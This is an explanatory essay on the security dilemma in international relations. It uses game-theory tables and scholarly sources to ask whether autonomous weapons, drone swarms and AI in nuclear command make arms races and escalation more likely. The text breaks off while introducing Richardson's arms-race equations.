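# The security dilemma and the race to build autonomous weapons and enforcement tools

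## What a security dilemma is and how to recognise one

A security dilemma arises when measures one actor takes for its own security reduce the security of others. The others arm in response, and the first actor, now facing better-armed neighbours, may arm again. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the early 1950s to explain how states that want nothing from each other can still become armed rivals. It remains a leading explanation for arms races, in which rivals build up their militaries unusually fast because they are competing with each other.

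A security dilemma may also explain why governments buy weapons and police equipment that act with little or no human direction. A government may buy them because it fears a neighbour that is buying them too. It may also want the neighbour's territory, already be at war, or want to support a domestic industry that needs orders. Telling these motives apart requires first defining which weapons and equipment count, then working out what the theory predicts.

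### Weapons, tools and enforcers

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone does not meet this definition because a person watches the video feed, picks the target and fires, though software may hold the aircraft level and fly it between waypoints. Of two drones that look identical, one may be an autonomous weapon and the other not, depending on whether a person or software selects the target. If an operator marks one particular truck and software steers the drone the last few hundred metres after the radio link fails, a person has still selected the target. The drone is an autonomous weapon if the operator marks only an area and software searches it and attacks whatever it classes as a truck. Older technology can also meet the definition, such as a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles.

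An enforcement tool is equipment used to impose rules or control by force or the threat of force, such as an armed police robot, a sentry gun or a drone. A sentry gun that opens fire on its own is also an autonomous weapon, but a police robot controlled by an officer is not.

Armed non-state enforcers have some of this equipment. These are militias, paramilitaries, vigilante groups, gangs, contractors and company guards that use force to impose order or protect interests. Such a group may exist only because someone who could stop it tolerates it. Toleration can have the same motive as building a weapon. For example, a government may leave a militia alone because a neighbouring country has one.

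### Where the idea comes from

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) gave the dilemma its name. Herz argued that when groups live alongside each other with no authority above them, each has reason to fear attack or domination, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. The rest then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, this competition has no natural stopping point. Herz applied the argument to individuals and groups as well as states, and later scholars extended it to ethnic groups inside collapsing states.

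The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time, in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he attributed the problem to fear and human sinfulness rather than the absence of a higher authority. *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, points out that Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats could overcome their mutual suspicion. An authority above the rivals would remove the cause of the problem on Herz's account, but not on Butterfield's.

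The American political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea into one that researchers could apply to cases. His book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasted two models of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both sides want safety, but each reads the other's precautions as threats. Each arms because the other did, out of fear rather than ambition, and firmness makes matters worse. In the deterrence model, one side wants more than it has and takes restraint for weakness, and firmness stops it.

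The same evidence can fit either model, but the two models lead to opposite advice. Jervis's standard example of a spiral is Europe before 1914. With that example in mind, Britain and France worried in the 1930s that a strong reaction to German rearmament would create a needless conflict, but Germany was not content with what it had. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, draws the same contrast for American policy today: the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but an insecure state is a harder problem because measures that would deter a greedy state may frighten an insecure one further.

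*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the navy as its main illustration. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. People in a well-ordered country can protect themselves without alarming law-abiding neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Jervis also described a domestic case where the dilemma arises, in which a policeman in a dark alley meets a suspect who is apparently armed, and neither can wait to find out what the other wants. He thought this could account for many shootings of innocent people, though he allowed that racism might also be present.

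### Two games

Two games from game theory model the choice between arming and holding back. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and eat well, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the others go hungry. Here the hunters are two states, A and B, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
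| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states. It earns each of them 4, while building alone earns 3, so neither wants to exploit the other. But A does not know what B will do. Suppose A puts the chance that B holds back at *p*. Holding back then earns A an average of 4*p*, because A gets 4 if B also holds back and nothing if B builds. Building earns an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, because A gets 3 if B holds back and 2 if B also builds. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is larger than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be larger than two-thirds. A government that wants only safety should therefore still build if it thinks its neighbour is 60 per cent likely to hold back.

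The threshold depends on the payoffs, especially the 0 that A gets if it holds back while B arms. Jervis argued that the harm from being caught unarmed drives the dilemma more than anything else. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, because A is large or surrounded by ocean, A would need only an even chance that B holds back. If it were worth −4, because defeat would mean the end of the state, A would need to be about 86 per cent sure. Jervis noted that after the Napoleonic Wars Britain could wait until an aggressor had revealed its intentions, but Austria could not because it had strong powers on every side.

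In the prisoner's dilemma one change makes cooperation far harder. Building alone is now worth more than mutual restraint.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, whatever B does, A does better by building (4 rather than 3 if B holds back, 2 rather than 0 if B builds). The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. If they play only once, trust doesn't help. If they expect to play repeatedly, each has a reason to keep the other's goodwill, and Jervis treated the repeated game as close to a stag hunt.

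Officials have reasoned along these lines without any game theory. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving or worsening its position. The memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the case in which neither side built, and Jervis remarked that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

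### Four worlds

Jervis argues that two things determine whether a state's precautions threaten its neighbours. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the weapons available at the time. The second is distinguishability, which is whether other states can tell that a weapon or posture is meant for defence.

The balance between attack and defence determines how far a build-up runs. Suppose a defender needs only 50 cents to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. If the rival spends another 100 million dollars, the defender needs 50 million to offset it, the rival then needs 25 million to offset that, and the reactions die away. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, the same 100 million leads to increases of 120 million, then 144 million, and the sequence keeps growing. Richardson's equations state this idea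 in general form. The balance also affects crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Where attack has the advantage, a state that expects war has a strong reason to strike first.

Jervis combined the two conditions into four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell defensive from offensive arms | Doubly dangerous: security seekers buy the same arms as aggressors and may have to act like them | A dilemma, but a milder one: each side's gain in safety exceeds the other's loss |
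| Others can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible; offensive purchases give warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the milder dilemma at top right, since fortifications usually favour the defender but armies with mobile guns can support an attack as well. Before the First World War, European leaders believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so they behaved as people do in the doubly dangerous world. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argued that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. Beliefs about a new kind of weapon may therefore drive a build-up long before a war shows whether they were right.

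Weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always offensive. Jervis cites a nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper that called knives and sword canes useless for defence and fit only for murderous attack. Most other weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive, and even a state that wants only safety might buy arms suited to attack. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, lists several reasons it might do so: attack may have a great advantage, the state may have allies to protect, it may need to retake ground lost early in a war, or the threat of a counter-attack may help to deter one.

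### How common is the dilemma?

Most of the later argument concerns two types of actor. A security seeker wants only to be safe and would leave others alone if it were. A greedy actor wants more than safety and would arm even if it felt secure. Glaser preferred the word "greedy" to "expansionist" or "aggressive" because a state may also expand out of fear.

Glaser asked why rational governments should spiral into mutual suspicion at all. Jervis had observed that states often cannot infer motives from weapons, and so they assume the worst. Glaser objected that if a frightened state and a greedy one would buy the same missile, a neighbour learns nothing about the buyer's motives from the purchase and has no reason to become more suspicious. For suspicion to grow rationally, the neighbour must think it possible that the buyer already feels safe. It may think so if it knows its own intentions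 are peaceful and supposes that the buyer knows this too, and it will then wonder why the buyer needs new missiles.

Fear can also change what a security seeker wants. Glaser noted that when its rival really is greedy, it may come to see expansion as useful protection, which shifts its preferences from those of the stag hunt to those of the prisoner's dilemma. An outsider would then have trouble telling it from a greedy state.

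Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, formalised this reasoning. In the model, each state is unsure whether the other is greedy and what the other believes about it. Kydd found that a build-up raises fear even when both states are rational and unbiased. However, some states that seek only security can show this by not building up. Weak states, and states for which arms races and war are especially damaging, are the most likely to do so. Their restraint has to carry a moderate risk, because a greedy state would lose nothing by imitating a concession with no military value, and a very dangerous concession would be too risky for a security seeker.

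Kydd later developed the point into a two-round model, which Yoder and Haynes summarise and test in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). They give a benign player 2 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting the other, 0 if both defect and −1 for cooperating alone. A hostile player instead gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 for mutual cooperation, with the other payoffs unchanged. Suppose a player thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign, and the first round counts half as much as the second. Suppose also that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, and that if both players cooperate in the first round, they do so again in the second.

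A benign player who opens with cooperation can then expect 0.2 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, against 0.1 from opening with defection. A hostile player can expect 0.2 from defecting and only 0.1 from pretending to be benign. Each therefore does best by revealing its type. If the first round counted as much as the second, the benign player would no longer cooperate. If it counted a tenth as much, the hostile player would gain by pretending. Kydd argued that there is always a level of stakes between these extremes that lets security seekers identify each other, however little they trust each other at the start.

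When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory, the signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted and worked best at intermediate stakes. But the players cooperated much less often than the model implies, even the best signals left them quite unsure about their partners, and low initial trust was a serious obstacle. Laboratory subjects may not behave as governments do, but the result suggests that restraint eases the dilemma without removing it.

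Offensive realists, who hold that states without a common authority seek as much power as they can get, expect even less from signals. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argued that a state can never be certain what others intend or how much power will be enough, so it can never safely stop seeking more. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he describes competition among great powers as endemic to the modern system of industrial nation-states. Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that a state's intentions cannot be reliably inferred from its domestic character or its behaviour. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he concludes that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete because of it.

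Acharya and Ramsay also claimed support for the pessimists from a formal model, in which countries have a small doubt about whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Yoder and Haynes object that countries in this model can only talk, which requires no sacrifice, whereas Kydd's reassurance depends on acts that do.

Randall Schweller argued in a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?" that once a greedy state exists there is no dilemma, only an aggressor and the states that arm against it for good reason. Glaser disagrees, and his argument on this point seems stronger, at least where governments do not yet know whether a rival is greedy, because the dilemma consists of that uncertainty.

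If Rosato is right, the dilemma is present in every build-up by a great power, so finding it in any particular one tells us little. If Schweller is right, there is no security dilemma when even one participant is greedy. Glaser and Kydd allow the strength of the dilemma to vary from case to case, so researchers can look for it. Liff and Ikenberry looked for it in the Asia-Pacific region's military competition in *Racing toward Tragedy?* (2014). They judged that the dilemma appeared to be an important contributor to the competition, but that nothing in the structure of the region made the outcome inevitable.

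### Other reasons to arm

Ambition is the rival explanation that theorists discuss most, but there are at least three others. One is that armed forces may need a weapon for a task at hand. An army already at war fears its enemy and reacts to it, but that fear is well founded, and a better weapon may be worth having whatever the enemy buys. Operational need can also set off a spiral that nobody intended. During the Cold War, the United States wanted anti-submarine forces to protect shipping to Europe, but Jervis pointed out that these forces might also hunt the submarines carrying the nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union relied on to deter an attack.

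Officials and companies may want weapons for reasons other than security, since budgets, careers and profits depend on them. Jervis noted that peaceful states find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex presses for more weapons.

Prestige is harder to separate from security because governments often mix them. Jervis quotes a French spokesman who said in 1930 that security included the world's respect for a people as well as the safety of its territory. He also describes Americans who wanted to match Soviet missile numbers even if the US deterrent was in no danger, because third countries might see a shortfall as a loss of will.

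### Five tests for a spiral

A build-up rarely has a single cause, and five tests help to judge how much of it is due to a spiral.

1. Reaction to a rival. The actor builds in answer to something a rival has built or seems about to build. A programme that began without regard to the rival's, or that keeps its pace when the rival slows down, counts against a spiral.
2. Fear as the motive. The people who decide expect harm from the rival and build to avoid it. Evidence that they mainly wanted territory, sales or standing counts against.
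3. No build-up without the rival. The actor would have done without the weapon if the rival had. A use for it that would remain after the rival disarmed counts against.
4. Both sides left less safe. Each ends up more exposed than before either began. A lasting gain in safety for one or both counts against.
5. Willingness to accept a checkable mutual limit. The actor would give up the weapon, or cap it, if the rival did the same and each could verify it. Refusal of such an offer counts against.

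Reaction is the easiest of these to observe but proves the least, because greedy rivals and firms competing for the same contract also watch each other. The third test separates motives much better, as an example from Jervis shows. France in 1940 could have used tanks to halt the German attack, but it would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Germany would have wanted tanks even if France had none, because only tanks offered a way through the French lines. France therefore passes the test and Germany fails it, although both countries had tanks. Because the test is hypothetical, the evidence is usually indirect, such as what an actor bought before the rival appeared or what it buys where it has no rival.

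Public statements are poor evidence of fear. Kaiser Wilhelm II told the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its fleet against Japan, a claim Kydd calls preposterous. Internal papers such as the railway memorandum are better evidence, and so are choices that require the actor to give something up.

The fourth test must compare each state's safety with what it was before either side began building up, because only that comparison can show a spiral that harms both. Jervis explained the loss of safety by saying that the rival's response takes back part of what the first build-up gained. Glaser replied that this shows only that a state is less safe than it was just after its own build-up.

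Accepting a limit doesn't prove that a government only wants security, because even players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming (3 against 2 in the table above). A greedy government might therefore sign, particularly if it hoped to cheat. Refusal is stronger evidence of a government's motives, provided that the checks would work. But in the stag hunt, a security seeker will also refuse if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to comply, so it matters whether the government objected to the inspections or to giving up the weapon.

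## Theoretical arguments about whether autonomy makes the dilemma worse

Inspectors can count missiles and measure ships, but they could examine every part of an armed drone without learning whether it needs a person to choose its targets. This difficulty is a large part of Altmann and Sauer's case against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They expected these weapons to start an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Altmann is a physicist and Sauer a political scientist, and both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academic critics of such weapons. In their view, no state had yet fielded the mobile weapons they had in mind, and they excluded older systems, such as ships' guns that shoot down missiles, as merely "automatic".

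Most writers on this question, whatever their view, argue from theory and analogy. Such arguments can show what a government would have reason to fear and whether arming would leave both sides less safe, but not what any government actually feared.

### Software that outsiders cannot see

Altmann and Sauer argued that turning a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon may take no new hardware and could amount to little more than ticking a box on an operator's screen. They thought that engineers in 2017 could already make a combat drone fire by itself using a simple pattern-recognition program. A nuclear weapon requires ores, centrifuges and a huge state effort, whereas many of the parts for autonomy come from civilian markets. For example, the price of the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Software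 is also easy to copy and steal. Altmann and Sauer concluded that if one leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very likely follow, including armed groups and states with low standards of reliability.

Seven years later, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, reported at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, across 16 countries. They added that governments and manufacturers are often vague about how well these drones choose targets and whether anyone has used them without human oversight. These findings fit the prediction that the technology would spread, but they would also fit if states bought the drones for wars they were already fighting.

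Autonomy also makes reassurance harder because other states cannot see it. A government that keeps a person in control of every shot accepts that its drones will react more slowly, which is the kind of risk that Kydd thought could show that a state only wants security. But its neighbour sees the same drones either way and has no reason to trust it more. Inspections would not help much, since Altmann and Sauer think that no state would let outsiders read its weapons' software, and that a cheat could change the software back within minutes after an inspection.

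Altmann and Sauer accept that a weapon's sensors and munitions largely determine its capabilities. A neighbour can therefore count a state's drones, estimate their range and payload, and assume that they can all choose their own targets. As with Glaser's example of a missile that any state might buy, buying the drones need not make the neighbour more suspicious, but the neighbour may still arm against a capability that the state has chosen not to use.

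Hidden capabilities could also cause a war without any spiral. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Rivals are therefore likely to disagree about who is stronger, and two governments might go to war out of overconfidence rather than fear, because each expects to win.

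### Cheap weapons in large numbers

In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones called Perdix, which made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation in flight. Altmann and Sauer expected armed forces to 3D-print such drones in large batches and release them from aircraft. Each drone would carry a few hundred grams at most, too little to destroy much. But a swarm could attack from many directions at once, killing leaders or damaging the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which a country's nuclear forces depend. A government with this ability could alarm a nuclear-armed neighbour even if it had no intention of using it.

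They concluded that swarms create a strong incentive to attack first, because swarms are cheap, put few soldiers at risk and are hard to stop. They conceded that countermeasures might change this. Engineers were working on lasers, microwaves and radio jammers, and nets or even trained hunting birds might work against small drones. These defences could also encourage autonomy, since cutting the link to an operator doesn't stop a drone that flies without one.

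Large numbers may not always help the attacker, however. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides spend more. If *D* is what the defender spends and *A* is the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success, the ratio *D*/*A* measures how easy it is to attack. If 1 million dollars' worth of drones can get through a defence that cost 3 million, the ratio is 3. Suppose both sides expand until it takes 20 million to get through a defence that cost 30 million. The ratio has fallen to 1.5, so attacking has become harder even though the technology has not changed.

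Earlier definitions often treated the ratio of attacker to defender spending needed for a successful attack as fixed, so that if an attacker's 3 million dollars beat a defender's 1 million, 6 million would beat 2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe found instead that, in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in both sides' spending helped the attacker when spending was low and the defender when it was high.

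While defences are thin, extra forces on both sides mostly help the attacker, who can send them through the gaps. For example, a country that can afford to wall only half its border gets little protection, because an attacker can go round the wall. Once the defender can cover the whole border, there are no gaps left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed through Belgium in 1940. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was a significant reason France had not extended the line.

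As two sides build up drone swarms, the advantage may shift first towards attack and then towards defence. Missile defence probably does not follow this pattern. If swarms do, a build-up would be most dangerous near its start. While defences are thin, offsetting a dollar of attacking drones might cost more than a dollar, so each side would respond to the other with larger and larger increases. Once defences are thick, it might cost less than a dollar, and the increases would shrink. A treaty that capped both sides at a low level might therefore hold them at the point where attack has its greatest advantage. All this depends on whether a defender can cover every approach to a target, which is far from certain when the attackers are small and can fly.

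*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also complicates the usual view that states fare worse the more the balance favours attack. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small forces are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to keep the peace and any war is a large one. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. Swarms might therefore do most harm if they gave attack only a moderate advantage. Between nuclear powers, however, even a short war could be catastrophic.

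### Fewer soldiers at risk

Uncrewed weapons keep soldiers away from the fighting, which is their clearest benefit, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this also makes it politically easier to start a war. Between well-matched rivals, they expect more low-intensity conflicts, any of which could escalate. Against a weaker country, an aggressor would face less opposition at home, and the victim might turn to terrorism or assassination because it could no longer inflict casualties on the battlefield. Better technology would not solve this problem, because more capable weapons let their owner risk even fewer soldiers.

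The total harm depends on how many extra wars there are. If machines cut deaths per war by 60 per cent, wars would have to become two and a half times as frequent to cancel out the reduction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that an increase in wars could outweigh the lives saved in each one, which is possible, but they don't show that it will happen.

The ability to attack without losing soldiers mainly tempts greedy states, since a state that seeks only security gains little from it. But such a state's neighbours may not know which kind of state it is, so they have more to fear once its leaders could attack without having to explain soldiers' deaths to the public. Weapons that a government bought to protect its soldiers can therefore make other countries less safe.

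On the other hand, a robot in the place of Jervis's policeman could let the suspect move first. As Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, supporters of autonomous weapons make the same argument about war. They say a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could delay returning fire. A government that has lost a drone also has less reason to retaliate than one that has lost a crew. These arguments are strongest for a single patrol drone that its owner can easily replace. If a swarm is a country's main defence, losing it could mean losing the war, and its commander may feel pressure to use it before the enemy destroys it.

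### The competition in speed

A remotely piloted drone reacts slowly because signals take time to travel and people take time to think. In March 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare, but might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor more willing to delegate. Two months later he asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and these turn out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*).

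Work's remarks are relevant to the third test because he described a step that his government would prefer not to take unless a rival took it first. But he made them publicly, as an official of a department that had made AI and robotics central to its plans, so they are weak evidence of what the department would have done without a rival.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees a classic security dilemma in the competition for speed, though he does not think military spending on AI is high enough to count as an arms race. When one state automates to react faster, others become less safe and automate to keep up. No state ends up with a lasting lead, and all have less control over their forces than before. Something similar happened with chemical weapons in the First World War. Germany developed them partly because it feared French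 work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without gaining much military advantage.

Speed makes it worse to be the only side that holds back in the stag hunt. That outcome was worth 0 in the original game. Suppose "building" now means letting machines decide when to fire, and a force that still waits for people to decide loses so quickly that the outcome is worth −3.

| Stag hunt at machine speed | B keeps people in control | B automates |
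|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in control | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| A automates | 3, −3 | 2, 2 |

If *p* is again the chance that B holds back, keeping people in control earns A an average of 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 3. Automating still earns 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 7*p* − 3 is larger than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent, compared with two-thirds in the original game. A government that is 75 per cent confident that its rival will hold back will therefore automate in this game, although it would have held back in the original.

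Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both governments, so neither has become greedier. But each now needs more trust in the other to hold back, and that trust is harder to earn because software is hard to observe.

The −3 depends on the assumption that the slower side loses badly, which may be wrong. Given the limits of AI at the time, Scharre thought that people and machines working together would make the best decisions, but that machines were faster. A fast force that makes poor decisions may defeat itself. *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative report on a seminar with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, records his warning that fighting at machine speed can speed up defeat as well as victory.

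### Machines that react to each other

*When Speed Kills*, an article Horowitz published in 2019, treats speed and control as separate matters. GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, identifies two features of autonomous weapons that might affect arms races and the stability of deterrence: they operate faster, and humans have less control over them. A weapon can have one of these features without the other. A ship's gun reacts in an instant, but only within limits its crew has set. An underwater drone may move slowly but spend months out of contact with its owners.

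The two features combine in the scenario that most worried Altmann and Sauer. Two countries in a severe crisis have swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. One swarm's software mistakes glinting sunlight for the flame of a rocket and has a split second to evade or strike back. If it strikes, the other swarm does the same, and a war begins before anyone on either side has made a decision. Neither country could have tested how the two swarms would interact, because neither had access to the other's software.

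Commercial algorithms have already interacted in ways that nobody intended. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. No one bought it, and one of the sellers stepped in. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did more damage, as high-speed trading programs helped drive down American share prices sharply. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that a regulator can impose these on competing traders, but states have no regulator above them and would have to agree on any such limits.

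Trading programs, however, have permission to trade all day, whereas a swarm can start a war only if someone has given it permission to fire in peacetime. A government could withhold that permission or keep its swarms away from the other side's. Armed forces also have selfish reasons to keep people involved, since a fast autonomous weapon might attack its own side before anyone could stop it. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge this incentive and accept that swarms need not cause escalation in every situation, particularly if only one side has them. Their scenario is most convincing where a government believes that waiting for human approval would make it lose the battle, which is also the assumption behind the −3 in the table.

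### Pressure to skip tests

Rivalry can also reduce safety before any fighting starts, if it leads governments to field weapons that they haven't properly tested. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and cites the history of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The programme planned 103 tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition called vortex ring state but ran only 33, which the US Government Accountability Office blamed on schedule pressure. In April 2000 the same condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. Four crashes during the aircraft's development killed 30 people in all.

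The V-22 case shows that armed forces sometimes skip important safety tests, but not that rivals make them do it. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. No rival's aircraft was involved, so the haste does not meet the first test for a spiral. Governments may well rush autonomous weapons for the same domestic reasons. Slow programmes can also cut corners. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from initial idea to operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

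AI adds problems with reliability and testing. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported that deep neural networks were immature in reliability and that it was unclear whether engineers could validate them in the usual ways. In 2019 the RAND Corporation found that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

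In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) doubts that this would lead armed forces to deploy unsafe weapons, because militaries want their systems to work. The American armed forces fear that they cannot fully validate AI, and this has been a major obstacle to their adopting it. Horowitz saw such obstacles firsthand while working on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, but the Pentagon perhaps takes testing more seriously than some of its rivals do. Even the Pentagon accepts a high level of risk. According to Scharre, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

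Suppose that, in the stag hunt, the risk of accidents lowers A's payoff from automating by one point, whatever B does. Automating now earns A 2 if B holds back and 1 if B also automates, an average of 1 + *p*. Keeping people in control still earns 7*p* − 3, which is larger when *p* is above two-thirds. With these numbers, a one-point fear of accidents cancels the whole effect of machine speed, but only if the government knows that the risk exists. If it trusts its machines too much, it will ignore the risk, and the threshold will stay at five-sixths.

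### How trust in a technology changes

For this reason, Horowitz puts more weight on what people believe about AI than on the technology alone. He describes three stages in the life of a new technology. In the first, people expect more of it than it can do. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement when a person's would be better. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews placed too much confidence in a system for identifying friendly aircraft, and their missiles hit their own side. In an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other reliable information.

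In the second stage, the technology has improved but people trust it too little. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that were already good enough to use, which probably made their armies less effective. With AI, such caution could lead a government to reject a warning system that would have caught a false alarm. In the third stage, people's expectations finally match what the technology can do. Horowitz thinks the danger to stability is greatest in the first stage.

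This means both sides of the argument about autonomy could be right at different times. But it gives no timetable, and Horowitz notes that some technologies never go through a period of hype. Each use of AI may also be at a different stage. If developers keep replacing systems with more capable ones, users may never have time to learn each system's limits, and the most dangerous stage could keep returning.

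### Nuclear forces

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Horowitz argues that the more confident a government is in this capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a first strike has more reason to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be similarly tempted to automate today.

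AI could worsen the security dilemma by helping drones and undersea sensors track submarines and mobile missile launchers. The dilemma could arise even if nobody wanted to threaten a rival's nuclear forces, as with the American anti-submarine forces of the Cold War. A rival that lost confidence in its submarines might automate more decisions. The country tracking them would then face a nuclear force more likely to launch by mistake, so both countries would be less safe, as the fourth test requires.

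Tracking launchers is difficult, though. An attacker would have to find launchers spread across a large country and strike them before they moved. At sea, drones have small batteries, and radio signals travel badly under water. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts even if the attacker has an AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues reply that governments that fear a first strike may be quick to launch in a crisis, even if that fear is mistaken. Their reply is sound because the security dilemma depends on what governments believe.

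Automation may also give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile launch by detecting it sooner. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that well-used autonomy could reduce accidents and buy time in a crisis, but warns that automation bias and fighting at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. A government could also use the same software to remove people from the process. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Faster detection would not have helped if no officer had been there to question the warning.

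There is little evidence so far about what governments will do. China, France, Britain and the United States have all said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that governments that feel relatively secure take fewer risks, but such promises are easy to make and hard to check.

Governments may also automate because they distrust their own armed forces. Horowitz points out that autocrats worry about officers who might disobey or turn their weapons on the regime, and that algorithms would let them rely on fewer people. That motive would remain even if every foreign rival disarmed, so it fails the third test. North Korea has both a vulnerable nuclear force and an autocratic government. If it automated its nuclear forces, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so out of fear of the United States or of its own officers.

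## Mathematical models and simulations of arms races

Between the world wars, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote two equations that remain a standard starting point for modelling arms races. They describe how quickly two rivals build up, given what each already has. If *x* is the size of state A's arsenal and *y* is the size of state B's, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

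The left side of each equation is the speed at which an arsenal grows. For state A, this depends on three terms:

- *ky* is the reaction term. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts.
- *ax* is the cost term. A has to pay for its weapons, staff them and replace them, so a large arsenal slows its own growth.
- *g* is the grievance term, a constant push to arm that would remain even if B had no weapons. It can stand for a territorial claim, ambition or pressure from arms manufacturers.

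The letters *l*, *b* and *h* do the same work for B.

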